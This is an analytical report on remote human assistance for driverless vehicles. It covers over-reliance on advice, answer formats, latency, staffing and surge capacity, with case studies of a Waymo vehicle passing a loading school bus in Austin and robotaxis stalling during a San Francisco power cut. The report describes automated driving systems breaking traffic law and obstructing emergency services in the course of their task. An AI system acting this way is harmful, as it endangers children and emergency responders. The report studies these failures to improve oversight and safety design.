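*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance on automated advice as accepting it when it is incorrect, and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is correct. An operator over-relies on a vehicle's messages by leaving a stuck vehicle alone because its message reads "Stopped In Congestion", or by taking over a vehicle that is working properly because it asked for help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people using automated systems have overlooked problems the system did not flag and have acted on wrong advice.

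Wrong advice can make people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. A remote operator builds trust in much the same way over weeks of correct messages.

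In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a mostly nursing sample accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and mostly trusted their own judgment. Perhaps the dermatologists relied on it less because specialists have stronger opinions of their own when they look at familiar images.

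The two errors can also occur together. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 72 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions using an aid that recommended the right direction 87.5% of the time. The students followed 72% of its correct turning advice and 68% of its wrong advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. At best, they chose the right direction about 67% of the time, and would have done better by always following the aid. In a second experiment, students were somewhat more selective, following 75% of correct advice and 57% of wrong advice. Showing them the aid's confidence in each recommendation made no significant difference.

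The evidence is mixed on whether operators rely more on the vehicle's message when they are hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites work in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and other work in which it reduced it. Remote centres should measure the effect on their own operators, using stops where the vehicle's message is known to be wrong.

### Making it easier to wait for the right length of time

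**Status updates during long stops.** A message such as "Door open, second passenger boarding" would have prevented the most common unnecessary intervention at Coventry, and participants asked for updates or a view of the cabin. Coventry University reports that operators valued clear and timely information but found too many messages distracting, so updates should appear only when something has changed and the stop has already gone on for a while. An update can also be wrong, and a false "passenger boarding" message would encourage an operator to leave a stuck vehicle where it is.

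Bogg and Birrell suggest that vehicles should confirm when all is well but send no message when they are unsure. This seems a mistake, because an operator could not tell an unsure vehicle from one with a broken data link, and in an event-driven centre nobody would look at a silent vehicle. Participants responded to 92% of explicit requests, so an unsure vehicle should send one.

The display could state an expected duration, such as "boarding at this stop usually takes less than 90 seconds", to help the operator judge when a stop is taking unusually long. The company has to choose what "usually" means. If it uses the time within which 90% of normal stops finish, 100 out of 1,000 normal stops a day will overrun with nothing wrong. Using 99% cuts this to 10, but the operator will take longer to suspect a vehicle that is stuck. A fixed figure may also discourage operators from looking before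 the time is up, so the display should not hide other signs of trouble.

**A prompt to look again before acting** could have the operator identify the problem before seeing the software's version, as already suggested for labels. A randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, supports this order. Beeps may also help. In a small driving study, *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), participants generally agreed that a selective beep raised their attention, and one described deciding "with more thinking process". But they had at most 2.5 seconds to decide, far less than a remote operator normally has.

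A second look takes several seconds each time, and operators who see the same prompt to check again on every request will soon click through it. Like the lock on the "Yes" button, the prompt should apply only to instructions that would make a vehicle move.

Operators could be required to record why they are still waiting (for example, "van driver returning") once a vehicle has stood still for a set time, perhaps a minute in a traffic lane and much longer on a hard shoulder. This would catch vehicles that an operator has forgotten, but it would also make acting easier than waiting, because only waiting would involve typing. Requiring a reason for either choice would fix this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar approach for human oversight generally, in which people document their reasons for agreeing with a system as well as for disagreeing, and a sample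 of the agreements is checked. Without those checks, operators could end up entering the same stock reason every time.

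## Answering the vehicle and checking the answer

An operator who decides to act must answer in a form the ADS can use, and that form affects how much the ADS can check before the vehicle moves. The ADS can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect, but a bare "No" gives it very little to check.

### Five forms an answer can take

| Form | Example | What the ADS can still check | What it has to take on trust |
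|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to a factual question | A bus's warning signals are off | Whether anything is in the way | The fact itself |
| Choice among options | The cones close the left lane, not the right | Whether the right lane is clear | Which lane the cones close |
| Approval of a plan | The vehicle may cross a solid line to pass a lorry | The whole path, up to the moment of moving | That the lorry has parked and is not queueing |
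| Drawn path | Waypoints lead round a parked car | Whether the path is drivable and clear | That this is a sensible place to drive |
| Direct command | The vehicle nudges forwards | Speed, connection and, if the designers allow it, nearby objects | The reason for moving |

The vehicle's checking is easiest to see when a remote agent draws a path for it. In its letter to Markey, Waymo cites a video in which an agent suggests a route and the ADS holds back because a cyclist is about to ride into it. When the road clears, the vehicle backs up to make room, the agent proposes merging again, and the vehicle merges. May Mobility's ADS can adjust or delay a suggestion as well as accept or refuse it.

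When the operator approves a plan that the ADS proposed, the ADS can check the plan again before moving. But the approval often implies a fact that the operator has not stated, such as that the lorry ahead is parked rather than queueing, and the ADS cannot confirm this just by checking that its path is clear.

Having the agent choose from a set of options limits the harm a slip can do, because designers can exclude anything the vehicle could not carry out. It also allows the agent's answer to be compared with the ADS's own estimates. If the ADS gave the left lane a 60% chance of being closed and the right lane 40%, either answer is believable. If the agent picks an option the ADS gave a 1% chance, someone should check again. The same comparison works for a yes-or-no question, as long as the ADS keeps its estimate after the answer arrives.

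When an operator commands the vehicle directly, the checks that apply depend on which ones the designers leave switched on. Tesla told Markey that its system limits speed and acceleration, and verifies the connection and the vehicle's health before accepting commands. It did not say whether the vehicle will brake for a pedestrian while an operator has direct control. Waymo's tool for clearing a fast lane moves the vehicle at 2 mph (less than a metre per second), which at least leaves time to stop.

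### The school bus in Austin

A Waymo vehicle passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 because it received a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The NTSB's preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather, a bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for these signals. A Waymo vehicle with nobody in it was coming the other way on the undivided road. The NTSB describes these events:

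1. The Waymo vehicle stopped, and was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The ADS sent a request with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the right-hand eastbound lane.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

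Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash. The NTSB gives only the order of events and no reason for the request. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the request, which is possible.

The NTSB also has not explained why the agent answered "No", so the two explanations here are guesses. The wording may have contributed, because the question combined two facts. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off, and the ADS could not distinguish the two. The traffic may also have misled the agent, since four cars had already driven past the bus, which would be odd if its signals were active.

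### The recall and the later incidents

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, but for a different fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December 2025, traces the earlier violations to an August 2025 software release that changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. A vehicle that had stopped for a bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this behaviour. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

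The update removed one cause of vehicles moving off when they shouldn't. In the January case, the vehicle moved off because an agent gave it a wrong answer, so the update may have worked as Waymo intended without stopping the vehicle from passing the bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria the ADS or remote assistance used to decide whether a vehicle could proceed near a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of any remote assistance in the incidents.

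Another Waymo vehicle passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) put the Austin school district's count of violations at 24 that month. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January (Education Week, 2026) and later added an incident from 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

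On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. NHTSA has kept the total confidential and has not published how many of the later incidents involved an agent. That number would show whether what happened in Austin was an isolated case or part of a pattern.

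Waymo replied that its vehicles have improved significantly around school buses and have received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging but incomplete, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras to record violations, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The NTSB was still investigating in November. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, and its recommendations will not be binding.

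### Whether the ADS could have refused the answer

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the seven companies' replies, says that every company gave an assurance that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, and concludes that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The doubt is fair, but it applies much more to some forms of answer than to others. Waymo's most specific statement was that the ADS is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", and that it tests this in every software release. Nothing in the Austin case suggests that this check failed, since the agent did not suggest a path and there was apparently nothing in the vehicle's way. However, none of the seven companies told Markey how often its ADS rejects advice, so outsiders cannot judge how well the check works even for paths.

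It is harder for the ADS to reject an answer to a factual question, because it would have to overrule a person on the point it had just asked about. Suppose the ADS estimates a 50% chance that the bus's signals are on, and agents answer this kind of question wrongly 2% of the time, whether or not the signals are on. After a "No", the chance that they are on drops to 2%, and an ADS that simply accepts the likelier state will drive on.

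An ADS can reasonably refuse an operator's answer about a fact, but only if it treats the answer as evidence and weighs it against its own. The rule for alert thresholds also applies to moving off. If passing a bus with active signals is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly beside one without, the vehicle should stay put unless the chance of active signals is below 1%, and one "No" leaves it at 2%. If the ADS had been 90% sure that the signals were on, a "No" would have left the chance at about 16%. A vehicle that was 90% sure would also have had less reason to ask, although Waymo's vehicles sometimes ask anyway. Waymo has not published whether its system weighs answers this way.

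Koopman also objects to how the industry assigns responsibility. He argues that, on its account, a remote person can supply information that directly causes a crash and bear no responsibility for it, because the computer was driving. He would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible, because he considers a computer that accepts bad advice to be at fault for accepting it. If the computer cannot handle the situation, he would have it hand the driving over completely to a qualified person. In Austin, a full handover would have made it clearer who was responsible, but the remote driver would have had to read the same lights through the same cameras.

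The companies usually reply that the ADS stays in charge of safety. Waymo made a version of this argument in the recall report, writing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people worked fully while its vehicles were passing buses. A vehicle that would have braked for a child is much less dangerous than one that would not. But the law requires drivers to stop before any child is in the road, because children run out unexpectedly and braking does not always succeed. A vehicle that relies on collision avoidance beside a school bus gives up the safety margin that stopping provides. The same reply would be no better as a defense of the Waymo vehicle that drove through a red light in January 2024.

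### Latency and response time

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and operator. Markey's office collected these one-way figures, in milliseconds (ms), from the letters and later correspondence.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
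| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not stated | Not stated |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sees serious risks in this spread and cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

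The delay limit for remote driving does not apply to remote assistance. A remote driver continually corrects the steering based on what the car has just done. With a 300 ms delay, a car at 30 mph travels about 4 metres, so every correction responds to a position the car has already left, and the driver may steer too far one way and then the other. A remote assistant sends a single answer, and the ADS keeps steering and braking using its own sensors, which do not depend on the network.

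The most important delay for an assistant is the total response time, from the vehicle's request to the arrival of the answer. Waymo gives its average as "a matter of seconds", including the time an agent takes to review the scene and reply. If the total is eight seconds, moving the agent from the Philippines to Michigan would save about 0.2 seconds on the round trip. A pedestrian crossing the road covers about 35 centimetres during a latency of 250 ms and about 11 metres in eight seconds. A company that wants answers to be less out of date when they arrive should therefore work on how quickly agents can understand the scene before it considers their location.

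Tesla is the exception because its operators can drive the cars remotely, so the research on remote driving applies to them. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a 300 ms delay, which is enough to hit a kerb or someone's foot. However, Tesla did not give Senator Markey a latency figure.

Markey's office raises high latency as a possible cause of the Austin error, but this seems unlikely. The stop arms were still out when the vehicle passed, so the agent's answer was wrong when given, not just outdated by the time it arrived. A picture that froze before the arms came out could have misled the agent, but that would be a connection fault rather than an ordinary delay.

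### Right when given, wrong when used

An answer can also be wrong by the time it reaches the vehicle, even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose a school bus has just pulled up with its signals off, and an oncoming vehicle stops and sends a query about whether they are active. Three seconds later, an agent opens the video and sees no lights. After another three seconds, the agent correctly clicks "No". Before the answer reaches the vehicle, the bus driver turns on the red lights and extends the stop arms. The vehicle then moves off because of the outdated answer.

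Zoox told Markey in a letter that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if what the tactician saw was out of date. This works when the ADS can perceive what has changed. For example, the robotaxi will wait if a cyclist has entered a suggested path since the tactician drew it. In the bus example, the ADS could not make out what changed, so it may not notice a conflict.

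With an expiry time, the ADS discards any answer older than a set age, then requests a new one or stays where it is. May Mobility told Markey that its system doesn't execute expired commands, but it described this as a cybersecurity measure and gave no time limit, so the purpose may be to stop an attacker from replaying an old command.

The right expiry time depends on how fast the fact changes. If a fact changes at random, on average once every T seconds, the chance that an answer is out of date after t seconds is

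1 − e^(−t/T).

Suppose a bus at a stop changes its signals about every 30 seconds, and a road crew moves its cones about once an hour. After five seconds, an answer about the bus would have a 15% chance of being out of date, compared with about 0.1% for an answer about the cones. To keep the chance below 1%, the ADS would have to use the answer within 0.3 seconds for the bus and 36 seconds for the cones.

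No agent can see, decide and reply in 0.3 seconds, so an expiry time short enough to keep up with the bus's signals would rule out every answer. A better approach is to split the question between the agent and the ADS. The agent can answer "Is this a school bus?", because the answer stays the same for as long as the bus is in view. The ADS can then watch the signals and stay stopped until it has clearly detected that they are off, or until the bus has left.

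The ADS should also count an answer's expiry time from the time stamp of the last live image the agent saw. If an agent studies a paused picture for ten seconds before replying, an ADS that counts from the click would treat the answer as new.

### A cautious default

A cautious default would have helped in Austin because it guards against both wrong answers and old ones. An expiry time would not have, because the answer was wrong from the start. Near a school bus, the vehicle would stay stopped by default, and an agent's "No" would not be enough to release it. The Waymo vehicle was empty, so waiting for the bus to finish loading would have done almost no harm.

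The recall remedy is a default of this sort, since Waymo changed the ADS so that it no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus. The same priority could apply to agents' answers. Companies already use cautious defaults when no answer comes, and Motional and Nuro told Markey that their vehicles also go to a safe state if they lose the connection.

A question can also be worded to guard against mistakes. An agent who overlooks a stop arm and an agent who sees that it has folded away will both answer "No" to the question about active signals. If the question were "Can you see that the red lights are off and both arms are folded?", agents would need to find the lights and arms before answering "Yes" and releasing the vehicle. A "Cannot tell" button that keeps the vehicle stopped would spare unsure agents from guessing. No published study has compared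 such wordings.

Caution can also apply to a whole fleet. Shepardson reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure its vehicles would obey the law, and that Waymo refused. Koopman suggests gentler measures, such as putting safety drivers in the vehicles or using online bus-tracking apps to keep them away from buses. If the vehicles never encountered buses, remote operators would not have to answer alerts about them.

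A cautious default works poorly when a situation does not clear up. For example, a bus might break down with its lights flashing and block the street for an hour. Someone then has to be able to release the waiting automated vehicle, but that decision should not depend on one agent's judgment alone.

### A second reader

A second reader is another agent who answers the same question separately, and the vehicle moves only if both answers allow it to. None of the seven companies told Markey that they routinely use one. If both agents work at the same time, the vehicle waits only for the slower one, but each question takes twice as much staff time. A second reader is therefore practical for questions about school buses, red lights or people on the ground, but wasteful for most others.

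A second agent helps more when the two agents make different mistakes. Suppose 10,000 requests concern buses whose signals are on, and each agent wrongly answers "No" to 2% of them. One agent working alone would wrongly release 200 vehicles. If the second agent's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second repeats only 2% of those 200 mistakes, so 4 vehicles are wrongly released.

The second reader helps less if half of each agent's mistakes come from the picture. In 100 of the requests, glare or a parked van hides the signals and anyone would answer "No". In the other 9,900, each agent makes about 100 mistakes of their own, and these coincide only about once. That makes 101 wrong releases, so the second reader removes about half of the errors instead of 98%, although each agent is as accurate as before. If the signals had an even chance of being on beforehand, there would still be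 about a 1% chance that they were on after two "No"s, which is roughly the point where going and staying are equally good choices.

A third and fourth agent would barely reduce the 101, because they would be looking at the same glare. It would help more to give the second agent better evidence, such as another camera's view, an enlarged picture of the side of the bus, or a replay from the moment it pulled up. The software should also hide the first answer from the second agent, for the same reason that it should hold back its own label.

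### Asking again when the sensors disagree

The ADS can supply some of that independent evidence. If an agent answers "No" but the lidar, which measures shapes with laser light, detects something the size of a stop arm sticking out from the bus, the vehicle should stay put and ask again. The new request should go to a different agent and describe the conflict, for example "Object extends from the left side of the bus. Is it a stop arm?"

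This requires a system that takes disagreement between sensors into account. Koopman recalls a Cruise robotaxi that hit a city bus, apparently because its camera-based software overruled the lidar, which had detected the bus. The behaviour of other road users is also poor evidence that an answer is correct. In Austin, four cars drove past the bus, so checking the agent's "No" against the surrounding traffic would have wrongly confirmed it.

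Asking again can make a mistake more likely if the vehicle moves off at the first "No". If each agent has an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering "No", the chance of at least one wrong "No" in ten requests is 18%. The ADS should therefore keep the earlier answers and weigh them together, so that one "No" after several "Yes" answers does not let the vehicle move off.

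## Staffing for ordinary demand and sudden surges

Second readers and repeated questions take up agents' time, so a company can use these checks only if it has enough people on duty. Staffing is usually expressed as vehicles per operator, but the meaning of that ratio depends on how the centre works. If operators monitor vehicles continuously, "five per operator" means each person watches five video feeds, and the limit is their attention. In a shared pool, the ratio is the fleet size divided by the number of people on duty, and whether it is workable depends on how often vehicles send requests and how long the answers take.

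Suppose two pools each have 43 vehicles per agent, roughly Waymo's ratio in February 2026. If each vehicle in the first pool sends one request an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, agents are busy 36% of the time. If each vehicle in the second pool sends three requests an hour and an answer takes a minute, each agent gets more than two hours of work every hour.

### How many vehicles one person can monitor

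*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports estimates that one person can supervise from 2 to 12 vehicles or robots, and attributes much of the spread to earlier studies that mixed watching with helping. For example, one person can handle two vehicles if each needs a minute of help after every minute it drives alone, or twelve if each needs a minute of help after every eleven minutes alone.

The Coventry team therefore tested watching on its own. In the experiment with the missing amber borders, participants handed stuck vehicles over to an imaginary colleague.

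| Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Participants tended to hand over vehicles that did not need it |
| 5 | Situation awareness was at its best, and monitoring was in its best range |
| 7 | Monitoring was still in its best range |
| 9 | Participants coped with short surges, though accounts differ on how well |

The paper's abstract reports no significant decline in performance at nine vehicles, but the university's press release, carried in IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*, reports a considerable drop. Both could be true if the drop varied too much among the 24 participants to be statistically significant, or if the abstract and release refer to different measures. The release also gives an average response time of 13 seconds and suggests that three vehicles were not enough of a challenge.

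A centre could use nine vehicles per operator as a limit for covering breaks. If three people monitor six vehicles each and one leaves for ten minutes, the other two have nine each. Planning a whole shift at that load would be unwise, since each trial lasted only 15 minutes.

The best range, five to seven vehicles, also depends on the set-up. Bogg and Birrell divided one 50-inch screen equally among the vehicles, so larger fleets meant smaller pictures. With five vehicles, a stop designed to prompt an intervention occurred about every two minutes. If real vehicles each needed help once an hour, an operator with five would wait 12 minutes on average between requests. That operator might manage more vehicles because there was less to do, or miss more requests because their attention had drifted, and a 15-minute trial is too short to show which.

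Staffing figures should also include the colleague who is assumed to take handovers. If one operator supervised five vehicles and each vehicle produced six handovers an hour, the colleague would receive 30 handovers an hour. At one minute each, they would fill half of the colleague's time, so the centre would need 1.5 people for five vehicles, or one person for every 3.3 vehicles.

The earlier experiments, with four vehicles at a copy of Valeo's control station and ten simulated trucks at Scania, did not compare fleet sizes, so they do not establish a limit.

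### How much work reaches a shared pool

The basic quantity for staffing a pool of agents is the offered load, the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average number of hours each takes to handle. It equals the average number of agents who would be busy if the pool were large enough to answer every request.

Companies withhold their request rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 active vehicles and 70 agents. In an ordinary hour, each vehicle sends one request, which takes an agent 30 seconds to handle. That makes 3,000 × 30 seconds, or 25 hours of work, so 25 of the 70 agents are busy on average.

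Then a problem affects the whole fleet. Each vehicle sends four requests an hour, and each request takes 60 seconds because the scenes are harder to understand. The offered load rises to 200. The 70 agents can answer 4,200 of the 12,000 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 7,800 an hour.

| | Ordinary hour | Surge in half the fleet | Surge in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
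| Requests per hour | 3,000 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| Offered load, in agents | 25 | 112.5 | 200 |
| Growth of backlog per hour | None | About 2,800 | 7,800 |

The middle column is more realistic because a local emergency would not affect every city, but the pool still falls behind. It does so once the load passes 70, which is 2.8 times the ordinary level. Twice as many requests, each taking 50% longer to handle, would be enough to exceed that.

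After ten minutes of the full surge, 1,300 requests are waiting, and one joining the back of the queue will wait almost 19 minutes. One that joins after an hour will wait almost two hours. If the surge then ends, spare capacity equal to 45 agents will take nearly three more hours to clear the backlog.

In the hypothetical surge, the pool of agents would keep up if vehicles withdrew at least 65% of their requests before an agent opened them. But a vehicle that has stopped to wait for an answer may have no other way to resolve its question.

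A large pool also handles ordinary variation better than several small ones. Suppose requests arrive at random, each takes 30 seconds on average, and agents are busy 90% of the time. Erlang's standard formula for such queues gives an average wait of about 31 seconds with a pool of 7 agents and just over one second with a pool of 70. This matters at Waymo, which sends each request only to agents certified for that type. If only 7 of the 70 agents on duty can handle a difficult type of request, the other 63 can't shorten that queue.

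### Why requests arrive together

Erlang's formula assumes that one vehicle's trouble is unrelated to another's. This is reasonable when one vehicle meets an odd arrangement of cones and another, across town, meets a parked lorry, but it fails when many vehicles have trouble for the same reason, such as a power cut, a road closure or a flaw in the software they all run.

Slow answers generate more requests. A robotaxi waiting in a lane obstructs the one behind it, which may send its own request, and the passengers in both start calling support. After the December power cut, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in a piece for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free particular vehicles in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent. An agent who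 takes whichever request comes next may spend a minute on a vehicle that is still blocked.

### The power cut of December 2025

When a substation fire cut power in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a hearing the following March. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and vehicles blocked firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation.

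Waymo had already acknowledged that a backlog of confirmation requests contributed to the congestion. At the hearing, it said the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline for police and firefighters. City officials said one response had taken almost an hour.

By a rough calculation, if each of the 1,500 stalled vehicles had sent one request at the same moment, 70 agents spending a minute on each would have needed about 21 minutes to reach the last one. Waymo gave the figure of 70 two months later, and it includes agents serving other cities. A vehicle released from one dark junction could then have stopped at the next and joined the queue again.

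Nobody has published how many of the stalls happened because agents were slow to answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. A vehicle that cannot reach the control centre will wait no matter how many agents are free. Waymo's account did not mention the phone networks, so it is unclear how much difference more agents would have made.

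Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The vehicles were apparently sending confirmation requests as their designers had intended. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its vehicles pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

Besides giving its vehicles information about outages, Waymo told the hearing that it had adjusted its driving system, given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a form of triage for operational problems. It would not tell the supervisors when it would increase its capacity to respond. The changes therefore seem mainly to affect how many questions arrive and the order in which staff handle them. It is not publicly known whether more people are now available to answer.

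### The Fourth of July, 2026

Waymo's next large disruption in San Francisco had similar visible effects, but there is much less evidence about remote operators. More than 100,000 people came to the city for the Independence Day fireworks. Dozens of Waymo vehicles were stranded in traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours.

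Waymo attributed the trouble to unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary about gaps in state oversight. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he also cited reports that manual overrides, which should let emergency crews take over a vehicle, "did not work as designed". Neither Waymo nor the mayor blamed a backlog of requests in these statements.

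A backlog is still plausible, because unexpected closures are a typical reason for a vehicle to request a new path. But more operators could not have recharged a flat battery or moved a car that was surrounded by other cars. The Fourth of July is therefore better evidence that a centre should plan for towing, charging and manual overrides as well as for vehicles' requests. It should not be cited as a second proven case of too few operators.

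Lurie asked for overrides that work, more openness before and after major events, and proof that automated vehicles can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons. The city made the clearest change in October, when it kept Waymo and Zoox out of the Presidio, the Embarcadero and much of the Marina District during Fleet Week, an annual naval festival. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* quotes officials who based the restriction on "lessons learned" in July. The city already used such restrictions for other large events, but had never used one for Fleet Week.

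### Long shifts and quiet hours

The number of agents on a rota overstates the number who are alert at their desks. Four companies gave Markey details of their shifts.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, alternating three and four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours from start to finish, with 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
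| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, for at most 5 days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. or 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Agents can log out when tired, and the software reassigns their work |

May Mobility's agents spend 84% of their shifts working. If the 70 agents in the hypothetical case took breaks at the same rate, about 59 would be available at a time, and they could answer about 3,500 requests an hour in the surge instead of 4,200. Companies that publish a staffing figure should state whether it includes people on breaks.

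Aurora's shifts are by far the longest. They mean fewer handovers between crews and give operators three or four days off a week, but an operator may have to judge an unusual road closure in the twelfth hour of a night shift. None of the four companies told Markey how error rates change during a shift, so outsiders can compare the shift rules but not how those rules affect errors.

Aurora, May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo all rely partly on operators to report their own tiredness. Aurora promises not to retaliate against people who do, and May Mobility says that taking an operator off duty for fatigue is not disciplinary. Tesla lets operators stop if they report symptoms, but its letter also warns that drowsy or fatigued driving may end in dismissal, so an operator who notices the problem late might prefer to hide it. Tired agents at Waymo log out, which is easier, but during a surge many may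 want a break when they are most needed.

Having too little to do is also a problem, and shorter shifts do not solve it. In the invented ordinary hour, each agent gets a request about every 84 seconds, which is enough to stay in practice. If each vehicle sent a request only once every ten hours, an agent would get one about every 14 minutes. The obvious way to save money would be to employ fewer agents. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved and that staffing will change accordingly.

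Cutting staff when demand falls makes sense for ordinary days but can leave a centre less able to handle an emergency. Suppose ordinary demand halves and the company cuts the pool from 70 agents to 35. The remaining agents are normally as busy as before, but if a power cut still produces 12,000 requests an hour, they can answer only 2,100. The company should therefore base the number of agents on the largest surge it intends to handle. Agents can use quiet hours to practise on recorded emergencies.

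### Choosing among the remedies

The five remedies below do different things to the full surge in the invented case.

| Remedy | Effect in the surge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | 130 more agents would match the average load | They are idle on ordinary days or arrive late |
| Ranking the queue | If 10% of requests are urgent, 20 agents can handle those | The other requests still wait |
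| One answer for many vehicles | If 80% ask about the same fact, the load falls from 200 to about 40 | One mistake affects them all |
| Limiting the fleet | 70 agents can support 1,050 vehicles | Passengers lose their rides |
| Letting vehicles decide more alone | If vehicles send 65% fewer requests, 70 agents can just keep up | Nobody checks the decisions |

**Reserve staff** are the simplest remedy, but they cannot cover a surge of this size alone. On-call staff who take half an hour to log in would find 3,900 requests waiting. Zoox says it monitors how busy its tacticians are and will bring in more, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Transfers help only if the other centre has people free, and in the invented case the 70 agents are already the whole company's staff.

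Ranking requests by urgency protects the people who would suffer most from a delay, if the software can identify which requests are urgent. A vehicle blocking a fire station may send the same message as one blocking a side street, so the software needs the vehicle's location and reports from the emergency services. The December delays are also a reason to keep a few people answering only the emergency hotline, however long the vehicles' queue becomes. This would cost little and would have addressed one of the city's main complaints.

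Operators can send one answer to many vehicles when it states a fact about an area, such as "signals in this district have no power". Waymo now sends its vehicles something close to this during outages. Each vehicle should still check its own junction, because power may return to one street before the next. A second agent should review a shared answer before it goes out, since one extra minute of work could prevent a mistake at thousands of junctions.

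**Limiting the fleet** works best before an event, as with Fleet Week. Once a surge begins, vehicles still need somewhere to park, and those already stuck cannot leave. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away might be a short-term solution, but that a hospital technician still has to get to work. In a review of remote operation, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues ask under what conditions companies should operate vehicles remotely, as well as whether they can. One reasonable condition would be that a company never puts more vehicles on the road than its staff could support in a foreseeable emergency.

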